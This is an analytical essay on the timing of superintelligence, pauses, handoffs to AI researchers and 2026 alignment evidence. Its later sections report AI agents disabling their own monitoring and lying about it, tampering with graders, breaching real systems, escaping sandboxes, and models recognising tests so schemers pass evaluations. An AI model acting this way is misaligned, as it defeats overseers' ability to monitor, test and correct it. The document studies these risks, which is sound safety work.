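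Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared AI with human mediators. In the study, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with an AI buyer who complained of receiving the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had left the other a bad review. Some disputes had no mediator, some had an AI, and some had an untrained person recruited online. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones did and suggested more trade-offs. They may also have been better at finding deals that suited both sides, but the evidence for this was marginally significant.

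The priorities in the experiment show what a mediator can add. Each side had 100 points to divide among the issues. The buyer gave 57 to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its review up. The sellers, on average, gave 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to removing that review. On these issues, the two sides get 53 points between them if the seller refuses the refund and the review stays up, but 87 if the seller pays and the review comes down.

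The mediators could suggest such trades because they saw both sides' priorities. Governments usually hide theirs, since a rival that knows what they most want can demand more in return. AI might be able to infer some of these priorities. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI that prepared people for mediation estimated their preferences with 36% less error than human mediators did. Judging by what people reported soon afterwards, it raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did. A government might welcome an AI that could find an overlooked compromise, or it might regard the AI as a tool for spying.

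*TradeWar* (2026), the experiment closest in subject to diplomacy, tests AI agents in a simplified, anonymous trade negotiation. *TradeWar* says it is not meant as a guide to real policy and warns that people could misuse better bargaining methods in diplomacy. An AI that helps one country win a negotiation could make its rival less willing to negotiate.

All these experiments were very different from arms control negotiations. The participants spoke for themselves, not for a government, and didn't have to worry about the other side secretly breaking the agreement years later.

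The software proofs by Anthropic and Theorem show that AI can already do some of the technical work of verification, but they covered ordinary software libraries, not inspection equipment inside a rival's data centre. AI may speed up the design of such equipment, but people still have to make it, install it and persuade both countries to trust it. If Plan A's monitoring equipment took one to two years to prepare and work began in December 2026, it would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028. OpenAI's automated researcher could then arrive up to nine months before the equipment is ready.

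### Predictions about the order

Carlsmith suggests, without arguing for it, that AI might become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. The mediation experiments give this some support. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) dates the Habermas Machine experiment to April and May 2023, so AI mediators outperformed human ones about three years before Claude outperformed its human baseline on weak-to-strong supervision. The mediators used a model that the Knight Institute essay calls relatively small and dated.

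The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap is less optimistic about using AI to buy time. It says AI may not become very useful for many of the direct methods, such as military work, hacking and surveillance, until well after it has tripled AI researchers' output. Both predictions could be right, because helping two delegations agree on wording takes less capability than finding a hidden data centre.

The roadmap also gives a rough rule for how much AI will speed up safety research. If AI makes AI research labour *x* times as productive, it makes safety research about *x*^0.6 times as fast. Tripling the productivity of AI research labour would therefore make safety research about 1.9 times as fast, and a 15-fold increase would make it about five times as fast. The table also shows how much safety work, measured at human speed, gets done in the time AI research labour takes to do a year's worth.

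| Speed-up of AI research labour | Speed-up of safety research | Safety work done per year's worth of AI research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 7.7 months |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 4.1 months |
| 50 times | 10.5 times | 2.5 months |

Safety research gets faster in every row but falls further behind. The last row may be too optimistic because, according to the roadmap, safety research will lag slightly more than the rule implies once AI research labour is more than 15 times as productive.

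The exponent is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. With a 15-fold speed-up in AI research, an exponent of 0.4 would make safety research three times as fast, and an exponent of 0.8 almost nine times. The table may also exaggerate how far safety falls behind, because it compares only labour. Capabilities research depends more on computing power than safety research does, so 15 times as much labour would make AI improve less than 15 times as fast.

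Claude's results in August look much better than this rule predicts, but they cover only work that a computer can score. Suppose AI does half of alignment research 20 times as fast and can't help with the rest. The research as a whole then goes 1.9 times as fast. For it to go five times as fast, AI would have to do 84% of the work 20 times as fast. AI could therefore get impressive results on measurable failures and still speed up the research only modestly overall.

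The rule also implies that a pause of a given length yields less safety work if it happens earlier. If governments pause AI development for six months when AI has tripled research labour, researchers get about a year's worth of safety work done. If governments wait until AI has increased research labour 15-fold, researchers get about two and a half years' worth done. So if coordination comes first, governments might do better to use it to set up monitoring and limits than to use up a short pause immediately.

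### Hard-to-check work and slow adoption

Automated alignment research slows down where people can't easily tell good work from bad. The roadmap warns that AIs are quite good at writing philosophy that seems valid but isn't. It suggests testing AIs on hard questions that people have already answered. For example, researchers could give an AI only what people knew in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy make sense in hindsight. They could also test whether an AI can rediscover unpublished safety research.

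Anthropic hopes weak-to-strong supervision could help here too. If a method worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AIs on vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project, where people can't mark the answers reliably. The mixed results on coding and the failure on Sonnet 4 suggest that Claude hasn't yet found such a method.

Researchers could test an AI diplomat on past negotiations in a similar way, but they would know only how the real talks ended. They can't rerun a summit to find out whether the AI's advice would have worked better.

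The larger obstacle to AI-assisted coordination is adoption. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It would let AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. Between governments, that would save time only if officials accepted what their AIs had agreed without repeating the deliberation themselves, which comes close to handing over the decision.

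People may not want AI involved in public deliberation at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* contrasts the optimism about the Habermas Machine with a survey in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for various deliberation tasks. The respondents hadn't seen what an AI could produce, so good experiences might change their minds. But people would have to accept an AI mediator before they could have those experiences.

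A treaty also has to pass through institutions. One that takes two years might need four months to draft, eight to negotiate, and 12 to ratify and set up inspections. If AI drafted the text instantly and halved the negotiations, the treaty would still take 16 months, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. A better mediator wouldn't help if one of the governments didn't want a treaty.

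As soon as an automated researcher works, a lab can run it on its own computers without asking anyone, but an AI mediator is useful only if both sides accept it. AI-assisted coordination could therefore come into use later than automated alignment research even if it requires less capability.

### Whether "first" has one answer

Which comes first depends on the tasks being compared. AI can already reduce measurable failures such as sycophancy and, in experiments, draft statements that people who disagree with each other will accept. Nobody has shown that AI can reliably judge whether an alignment method will work on superintelligence, or persuade a reluctant government to accept limits on its AI projects. Either alignment research or coordination can look years ahead if its easy tasks are compared with the other's hard ones.

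Some of the hard tasks in alignment research and coordination also need similar abilities. Advising a government on whether its rival will keep a promise requires an AI to predict the behaviour of people who may be lying, and judging whether another AI is scheming requires much the same with a less familiar mind. AI may become good at both at about the same time, when people would also have most reason to worry about whether the adviser itself was lying.

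Whether a lab or a government now uses AI first for alignment research or for coordination may matter less than which people the AI frees and what they do next. Wen and colleagues note that working on well-defined alignment problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer ones that need human judgement. Labs can already give many of the well-defined problems to AI.

AI-assisted coordination needs more practice before anyone relies on it. The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua could be a good place to start, since their participants have already worked on shared definitions of AI terms. That work requires finding wording both sides accept, which is similar to what the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, did. A bad draft would do little harm in unofficial talks, and each side could run its own AI mediator and compare the results.

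## Bostrom's timing model and the cost of waiting

About 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, most of the people who die during a delay would miss the chance of a far longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long people should wait for safer AI, given that some of them will die before it arrives.

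Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, whereas he compares it to a risky operation for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient can wait in case a better surgeon turns up, but may die first.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, modeled as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone at once.

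If people had to choose between launching today and never launching, and wanted only to maximise their expected years of life, they should accept a risk of up to 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, slightly more than the 40 they would have otherwise. This limit depends heavily on how much the new medicine extends life. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

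But people can also launch later, when AI may be safer, so Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long to wait.

### When another year of waiting pays

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. On average, 500 of 1,000 people now alive would survive it. If the launch happens a year later, 25 of the 1,000 die of other causes first. The risk then has to be below about 48.7% for more than 500 of the remaining 975 to survive on average.

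Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe at launch, *m* the background risk of dying each year, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety work lowers *R*. Someone who launches now survives with probability 1 − *R*, and someone who waits a year survives with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *R* + *d*). Waiting is better when *d* is greater than *m*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *m*), which is about *m*(1 − *R*) because *m* is small.

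At a 50% risk, *R* must therefore fall by more than 1.25 percentage points a year if *m* is 2.5%, and by more than 0.375 points if *m* is 0.75%. This rule simplifies Bostrom's model, which also counts the years that people live while they wait. Counting those years lowers both thresholds by about 0.07 points.

A higher risk makes another year of waiting easier to justify, because people who die during that year lose a smaller chance of a long life. With *m* at 2.5%, a year's wait must lower the risk by at least 2.25 points when *R* is 10%, but by only 0.25 points when *R* is 90%. The risk still has to keep falling, because if it stays at 90%, waiting only means that some people die before they can take their 10% chance.

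The rule takes only the next year into account, so it can give the wrong answer when progress comes late. Suppose the risk stays at 90% for 15 years while scientists learn to enhance human intelligence, and the enhanced researchers then quickly cut it to 10%. Under the yearly rule, people would launch at once and have a 10% chance of survival. If they wait 15 years, they have a 62% chance, even with 2.5% of them dying each year. People who favour MIRI's halt expect something like this late improvement, so they can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still want a long delay.

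### How long to wait

In Bostrom's basic model, safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, so a 10% yearly improvement lowers a 50% risk to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The table lists the best delays for different starting risks from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column follows from the paper's formula and applies whenever the best delay is greater than zero.

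| Share of risk removed each year | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

In Bostrom's model, the starting risk affects how long people should wait but not how much risk they should accept at launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people who start at 99% should wait only six and a half years longer than people who start at 50%. Both groups should launch when the risk reaches 19%, because another year of work would then lower it by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die during that year. Many people would be shocked by accepting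 a 19% chance of killing everyone. This threshold follows from counting only people now alive and valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years.

The rows also show that if automated alignment research raised the yearly improvement in safety from 10% to 50%, people who start at a 50% risk should wait 3.9 years instead of 9.4 and would launch at a 3% risk instead of 19%. A halt that left researchers with only weak models might slow the improvement and have the opposite effect.

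Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people value. With a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly improvement, the best delay was 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each later year. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7, and it rises again to 8.4 if extra years matter less to people who already have many. These changes are modest, but at a 1% yearly improvement the same three steps take the best delay from nothing to 29 years, back to nothing, and then to 4.4 years. The best delay is therefore much more sensitive to these assumptions when safety research is going badly.

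The best date also differs from person to person. If launching now carries a 50% risk, someone with a 10% chance of dying in the coming year should agree to wait that year only if waiting would cut the risk by at least five percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old should wait for almost any reduction in risk. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time left.

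### Hurrying towards a late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study that system and use its help. In one illustrative schedule, the risk from deploying the system falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 26%.

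If developers could immediately build a system that would normally take them ten years, the best choice in the model is to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It resembles Carlsmith's case for pausing in the sweet spot, though Carlsmith doesn't conclude that everyone should hurry to get there.

The advice assumes that someone will be able to stop development when the time comes. The sooner developers reach that point, the less time governments have to build monitoring equipment and agree on how to use it, so there might be no way to slow them down by then. Bostrom says that nobody fully controls the timing, and that his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

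Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His description is fair to the paper's advice about the years before the system exists, but less fair to the pause that follows. In the paper's online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom accepts that the paper takes only one moral view and adds that he wouldn't argue that it is the correct one.

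### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks a death rate of 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives almost the same rate.

The two rates differ because most people now alive will die decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. At that rate, 22% of these people would die within ten years, compared with 7% at Carlsmith's rate. The real figure is probably somewhat above 7%, since this group gets older and nobody new joins it. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's rate is much more accurate.

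With this lower death rate, applying the simple rule to Bostrom's late-pause schedule gives a best pause of 6.3 years instead of 1.3. In the basic model, with a 50% starting risk and a 10% yearly improvement, the delay grows from 9.4 years to about 20, though a constant death rate of 0.75% is too low for a delay that long.

Carlsmith's larger objection is that Bostrom leaves out future people. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a long future should replace the yearly risk of individual death with the yearly risk that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends that future first. Carlsmith puts this risk at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. At a 50% AI risk, waiting is then worthwhile if the AI risk falls by more than 0.05 percentage points a year, a threshold 25 times lower than with Bostrom's death rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect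 Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes a similar comparison and concludes that delay tends to help if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined.

Taking both kinds of loss together, Carlsmith estimates that the risk from AI has to fall by between 0.1 and one percentage point a year to justify waiting. He thinks safety researchers could quite easily achieve that for years, though maybe not for decades. He therefore expects that if the world could start and stop a pause sensibly, it would delay superintelligence for at least a few years and possibly much longer.

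His biggest doubt is that other dangers may grow during the pause, for instance if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons. If the yearly risk from such dangers rose from 0.1% to 2%, the threshold at a 50% AI risk would rise from 0.05 points to one point. Superintelligence might not remove those dangers quickly, in which case launching early would help less. AI could also make waiting safer, for example by improving medicine or defences against pandemics.

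Carlsmith also doubts that the model describes what living people want. If they valued 1,400 years of life as the model assumes, they should be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives. Most aren't, and he doesn't think they are clearly making a mistake.

He also warns others who favor restraint against asking for too long a pause. Some talk as though a pause would be worth it even for a 1% risk, however slowly that risk was falling. Others would keep the pause until there was a formal proof of safety or nearly every expert agreed. But a 1% risk can fall by only one percentage point. If other catastrophes carry a risk of 0.1% a year, about ten years of waiting would cancel the entire gain, even if the AI risk fell to zero. An advocate who asks for longer needs to explain why the other risks are lower or the AI risk is higher.

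### Irreversible choices and option value

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows the risk. In practice people don't, but they may learn more about it while they wait. When a choice can't be undone, economists now usually call the value of this learning quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced the idea in 1974.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Suppose clearing the forest is worth 120, and keeping it will turn out to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal chances, depending on what biologists find. If the owner must decide today, keeping it is worth 110 on average, so clearing is better. If the owner can wait for the biologists, he can keep the forest if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20. The average is then 160, so the chance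 to wait and learn is worth 160 − 120 = 40.

The gain from waiting comes from learning something that could change the decision. If the biologists never report, or the owner would clear the forest whatever they said, waiting gains nothing. Environmental economists developed the idea for land, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how it relates to similar work on investments that companies can't reverse.

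Option value is a reason to delay an irreversible action, though it is sometimes used as an argument against ever taking one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that acting at once can still be right if the benefit is large enough. They also distinguish learning while waiting from learning by acting. A biologist can study a forest's plants while the forest stands, which favours waiting. But an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil, which favours at least some drilling.

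During a pause, researchers can learn from existing models, build better tests and study how models deceive people. They may learn other things only by building a stronger system or giving it real responsibility. The late burst of safety progress in Bostrom's model depends on this second kind of learning, and so does his case for hurrying.

Governments can also develop the ability to pause without using it, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". A monitoring system costing a few billion dollars might never lead to a pause, but it would let governments respond if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they expected.

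### Testing before a handoff

A lab that is ready to hand alignment research to AI faces the same choice as the owner of the forest. Suppose that a handoff today would have a 70% chance of success. The lab could first spend time on a test that catches 80% of misaligned systems but also rejects 10% of aligned ones. If the test rejects the system, the lab has a fallback, perhaps an older model or an emergency agreement with its rivals, that succeeds half the time.

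- There is a 63% chance that the system is good and passes, so the handoff succeeds.
- There is a 6% chance that it is misaligned and passes, so the handoff fails.
- There is a 31% chance that the test rejects it. The lab then uses the fallback, which adds 15.5 points to the chance of success.

Waiting for the test therefore raises the chance of success from 70% to 78.5%, as long as nothing goes wrong outside the lab in the meantime. If the probability of an outside catastrophe during the wait is *x*, the lab should test when 0.785 × (1 − *x*) is greater than 0.7, so *x* must be below about 11%. The test can take up to five and a half months if the outside risk is 2% a month, or just over two months if it is 5% a month.

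| Chance that a handoff today succeeds | Chance if the lab tests first | Highest acceptable outside risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 26% |
| 70% | 78.5% | 11% |
| 90% | 89.5% | None |

A lab that is already 90% confident that its system is good shouldn't use this test, because it would reject too many good systems. In the 70% case, a rejected system still has a 23% chance of being good. If the lab's fallback has a lower chance of success than that, the lab should hand off anyway, so it has no reason to run the test. A lab that wants its safety tests to affect what it does needs to prepare a fallback that is more likely to succeed than a rejected system.

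The example also assumes that the lab knows how good the test is, which is doubtful when models can recognize a test. If the test caught only 40% of misaligned systems, waiting would be worth 72.5%, and the highest acceptable outside risk would drop to about 3%.

Bostrom also ran a version of the model with repeated tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better in both scenarios because they launch early if the results are good and keep working if they aren't. The gains are small, at most about 4%, partly because he assumed that the tests were infrequent and couldn't distinguish a 10% risk from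 a 20% one.

### What a delay can make permanent

People who prefer delay often say that a pause can be ended, while a failed handoff can't be undone. This argument is strong if the handoff would end in an AI takeover. But delay has irreversible effects too, most obviously for the people who die during it. OECD's chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where governments can't recover the money they spend if they act or undo the warming if they wait.

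What a delay makes permanent depends on who imposes it and how. Bostrom compares three kinds:

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | What may be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | A rival catches up | The lost lead |
| One government | The government lifts its moratorium | Development that has moved abroad or into the military |
| Many countries together | They lift the ban, or it breaks down | The system that enforces the ban, or the ban itself |

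He finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But pausing uses up the company's lead, and if the company learns nothing during the pause, it will face the same decision later with less time. Carlsmith similarly worries that if democracies slow down and authoritarian governments don't, the democracies may never regain their position.

A pause by one or more governments lasts longer, but it also creates institutions. Carlsmith isn't very worried about a national regulator, because it can approve AI systems without building or controlling any, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral body that they would all trust with their secrets. That pushes governments towards a single joint project or enforcement by one dominant power, and whoever runs either may not want to give it up.

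A pause can also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. If officials are mostly healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have good personal reasons to postpone the launch again. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of an indefinite pause, and cites existing bans that may never be lifted. Competition between countries would probably prevent such a pause, as Bostrom says, unless an international ban had removed the competition.

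If the pause breaks down instead, Davidson's dry tinder could make the race that follows faster, and hidden projects may have caught up. The world would also have had less practice living with slightly weaker AI. A pause that comes too early can also fail if people decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when they need one.

These dangers weaken the claim that delay keeps every option open, but most are less final than an AI takeover. Voters can abolish an agency, and a country that has lost its lead may still influence what happens next. The exceptions are a permanent dictatorship and a restarted race that ends in disaster. Some of the others are also easier to prevent. For example, governments can give a pause an end date, so that extending it takes a new decision.

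### Handing off in parts

A handoff can also be less final than the argument assumes. In their essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny treat trust in AI and human control over it as matters of degree. A lab might rely completely on AIs for some tasks and still check their work on others. If the AIs were good at research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of AIs was ready to take over.

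A partial handoff is like the oil company's first well. The lab learns how the AIs behave when people really depend on them, at less risk than in a full handoff. How much it learns depends on how closely small tasks resemble large ones. An AI that runs a month of experiments honestly may behave differently once it controls the training of its successors. If so, the lab can't get the most important information from a partial handoff.

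If the AIs keep accepting correction after a full handoff, people may also be able to undo some failures. The easier it is to undo a handoff, the less reason a lab has to wait. If people could recover from 30% of failed handoffs in the test example, handing off at once would be worth 79% and testing first 80.3%. The lab should then test only if the outside risk is below 2%, compared with 11% when failure is final.

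But people are most likely to be able to reverse a handoff when the AI means well, as with one that manages a project badly but steps aside when told to. An AI that was only pretending to accept correction would resist when people tried to take back control. So a lab that counts on reversing a handoff still has to find out whether its AIs are scheming before it hands over anything that would let them resist. Until then, it can give them tasks that people could take back even from a hostile AI.

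## Model behaviour in 2026 and the labs' pacing proposals

Before a lab hands anything important to its AIs, it has to judge whether they are scheming, mostly from how they behave in tests and at work. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, and a few weakened the monitoring around them. Newer models scored much better on alignment tests, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing them. By the end of November, the heads of both companies were asking for limits on the pace of AI development.

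### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

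Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was most alarmed by a case involving a large group of OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to tamper with the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months, equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet.

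Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude got into real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In nine runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

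Such behaviour looks rare or common depending on which cases are counted. After finding that its first search had missed a case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of less than one in 100 million. But Claude can have had a similar opportunity in only a few of those transcripts. AISI's exercise did give Claude such an opportunity, and the rate there was one in five. A handoff would be more like the exercise, because capable AIs would be working for a long time on hard tasks with access to the outside world. Anthropic's search could also have missed any misbehaviour that Claude tends to excuse, because Claude reviewed the transcripts.

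### The November tests of Claude Mythos 5.2

In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". By September Anthropic had disclosed the incidents, and it raised the rating to "low" for the next version, Mythos 5.1. It gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the November rating, though he calls Anthropic's judgements about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold "a function of vibes".

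The most encouraging result came from a test of whether models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate fell more than twelvefold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 within months.

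Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean the model knew it was being evaluated, and an honest model might consider the possibility too.

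Anthropic also looked for cases where models suspected a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

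A rough calculation shows why that matters for the sandbox result. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 43% of scenarios, an overall rate of 3.1% means it misbehaves in 5.4% of the others, still far better than Mythos 5. If it suspects one in 96%, it misbehaves in about 78% of the others. Neither the 43% nor the 96% comes from the sandbox test, so the true rate in unsuspected scenarios could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

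Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Claude's instructions in the four incidents described a simulation, and an AI that thinks nothing is real has less reason to be careful. Anthropic therefore asks Claude, in its written guidance, to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and a lab that achieved it could trust its tests even if its models recognised every one.

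XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may be better trained or better at recognising tests. Better training would mean the labs are getting closer to AIs they could hand work to, but if the models are recognising tests, the labs have mostly lost a way of finding out whether they are getting closer.

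### How much a passed test proves

Bayes's rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Imagine 1,000 AI models, of which 200 are scheming and 800 are aligned, so a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being a schemer. An aligned model passes an alignment test 95% of the time, and a schemer passes 30% of the time. Then 760 aligned models and 60 schemers pass. A model that passes has a 60 in 820 chance of being a schemer, or about 7%.

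If schemers recognise the test in 96% of cases and then pass as often as aligned models do, 192 of the 200 schemers recognise it and about 182 of those pass. Of the eight that don't, two or three pass. A model that passes then has about a 185 in 945 chance of being a schemer, or 19.6%, which is almost the same as before the test.

If *p* is the estimated chance, before the test, that a model is scheming, *a* the chance that an aligned model passes and *q* the chance that a schemer passes, then the chance that a model that passed is scheming is *pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)*a*). When *q* is close to *a*, this chance is close to *p*.

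| Share of tests that schemers recognise | Chance of scheming after a pass | Chance of scheming after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 78% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 74% |
| 50% | 14.1% | 65% |
| 96% | 19.6% | 28% |

The last column shows that failures become less informative too. When schemers recognise nearly every test, most models that fail are aligned ones that made a mistake.

Running more tests helps only a little. At a 96% recognition rate, a model would have to pass 42 tests to lower the chance that it is scheming as much as passing one unrecognised test would. Even this figure assumes that the tests are independent, but a schemer that recognises one test would probably recognise others like it.

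Whether the difference matters depends on the risk of catastrophe the lab would face if it kept control. In the earlier model of a rushed handoff, a lab facing a 20% risk should hand off only if the chance of a bad start is below 11%. If scheming is the only kind of bad start, passing one test that schemers don't recognise is enough to justify the handoff, but passing one that they recognise 96% of the time isn't. For a lab facing a 50% risk, the limit is 44%, so it should hand off after a pass on either test and could have done so without testing.

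The example doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is scheming, or that the chance is anywhere near 20%. A reader who put the chance at 1% before an uninformative test could still think scheming unlikely afterwards, but that confidence would have to rest on something other than the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that severe, undetected misalignment affecting nearly everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It judges that each of these alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but less so if they share a weakness. If models recognise tests, for instance, both the new results and the good record of earlier models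 are less reassuring. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The report also says Anthropic thinks its precautions are likely to prevent a catastrophe if it knows about a model's misalignment or the misalignment appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to if the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive. Anthropic therefore depends most on its tests when a model would have the most reason to behave deceptively in them.

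Models also seem to recognise tests most often where doing so does the most harm. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy. This may be because a scenario in which an AI could seize power looks too much like a test.

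### Leike's and Hubinger's readings

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic and see the same models, but they draw different lessons from how well those models behave. Early in 2026 Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* that the field was making real progress. If he is right, developers can measure and reduce most misbehaviour, and stronger models should keep improving on the measures developers work on. People wouldn't need a method for aligning superintelligence straight away, because AIs would help find one, as in Leike's 2022 plan for an alignment MVP.

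Hubinger had argued in late 2025 that the hard part of alignment was still ahead, because people can still check most of what today's models do, and good behaviour under those conditions shows little about AIs that are smarter than their supervisors. He also worried that training AIs on long tasks could reward them for seeking resources and influence, since having these may help with many such tasks. If he is right, new problems should appear as AIs work for longer with less supervision, and methods that work today may stop working.

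The evidence since then supports parts of both. The drop in the sandbox test from 39% to 3.1% fits Leike's optimism, as does Claude's success in August at correcting measurable alignment failures in other models. But the improvement was not steady. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, behaved worst in these tests.

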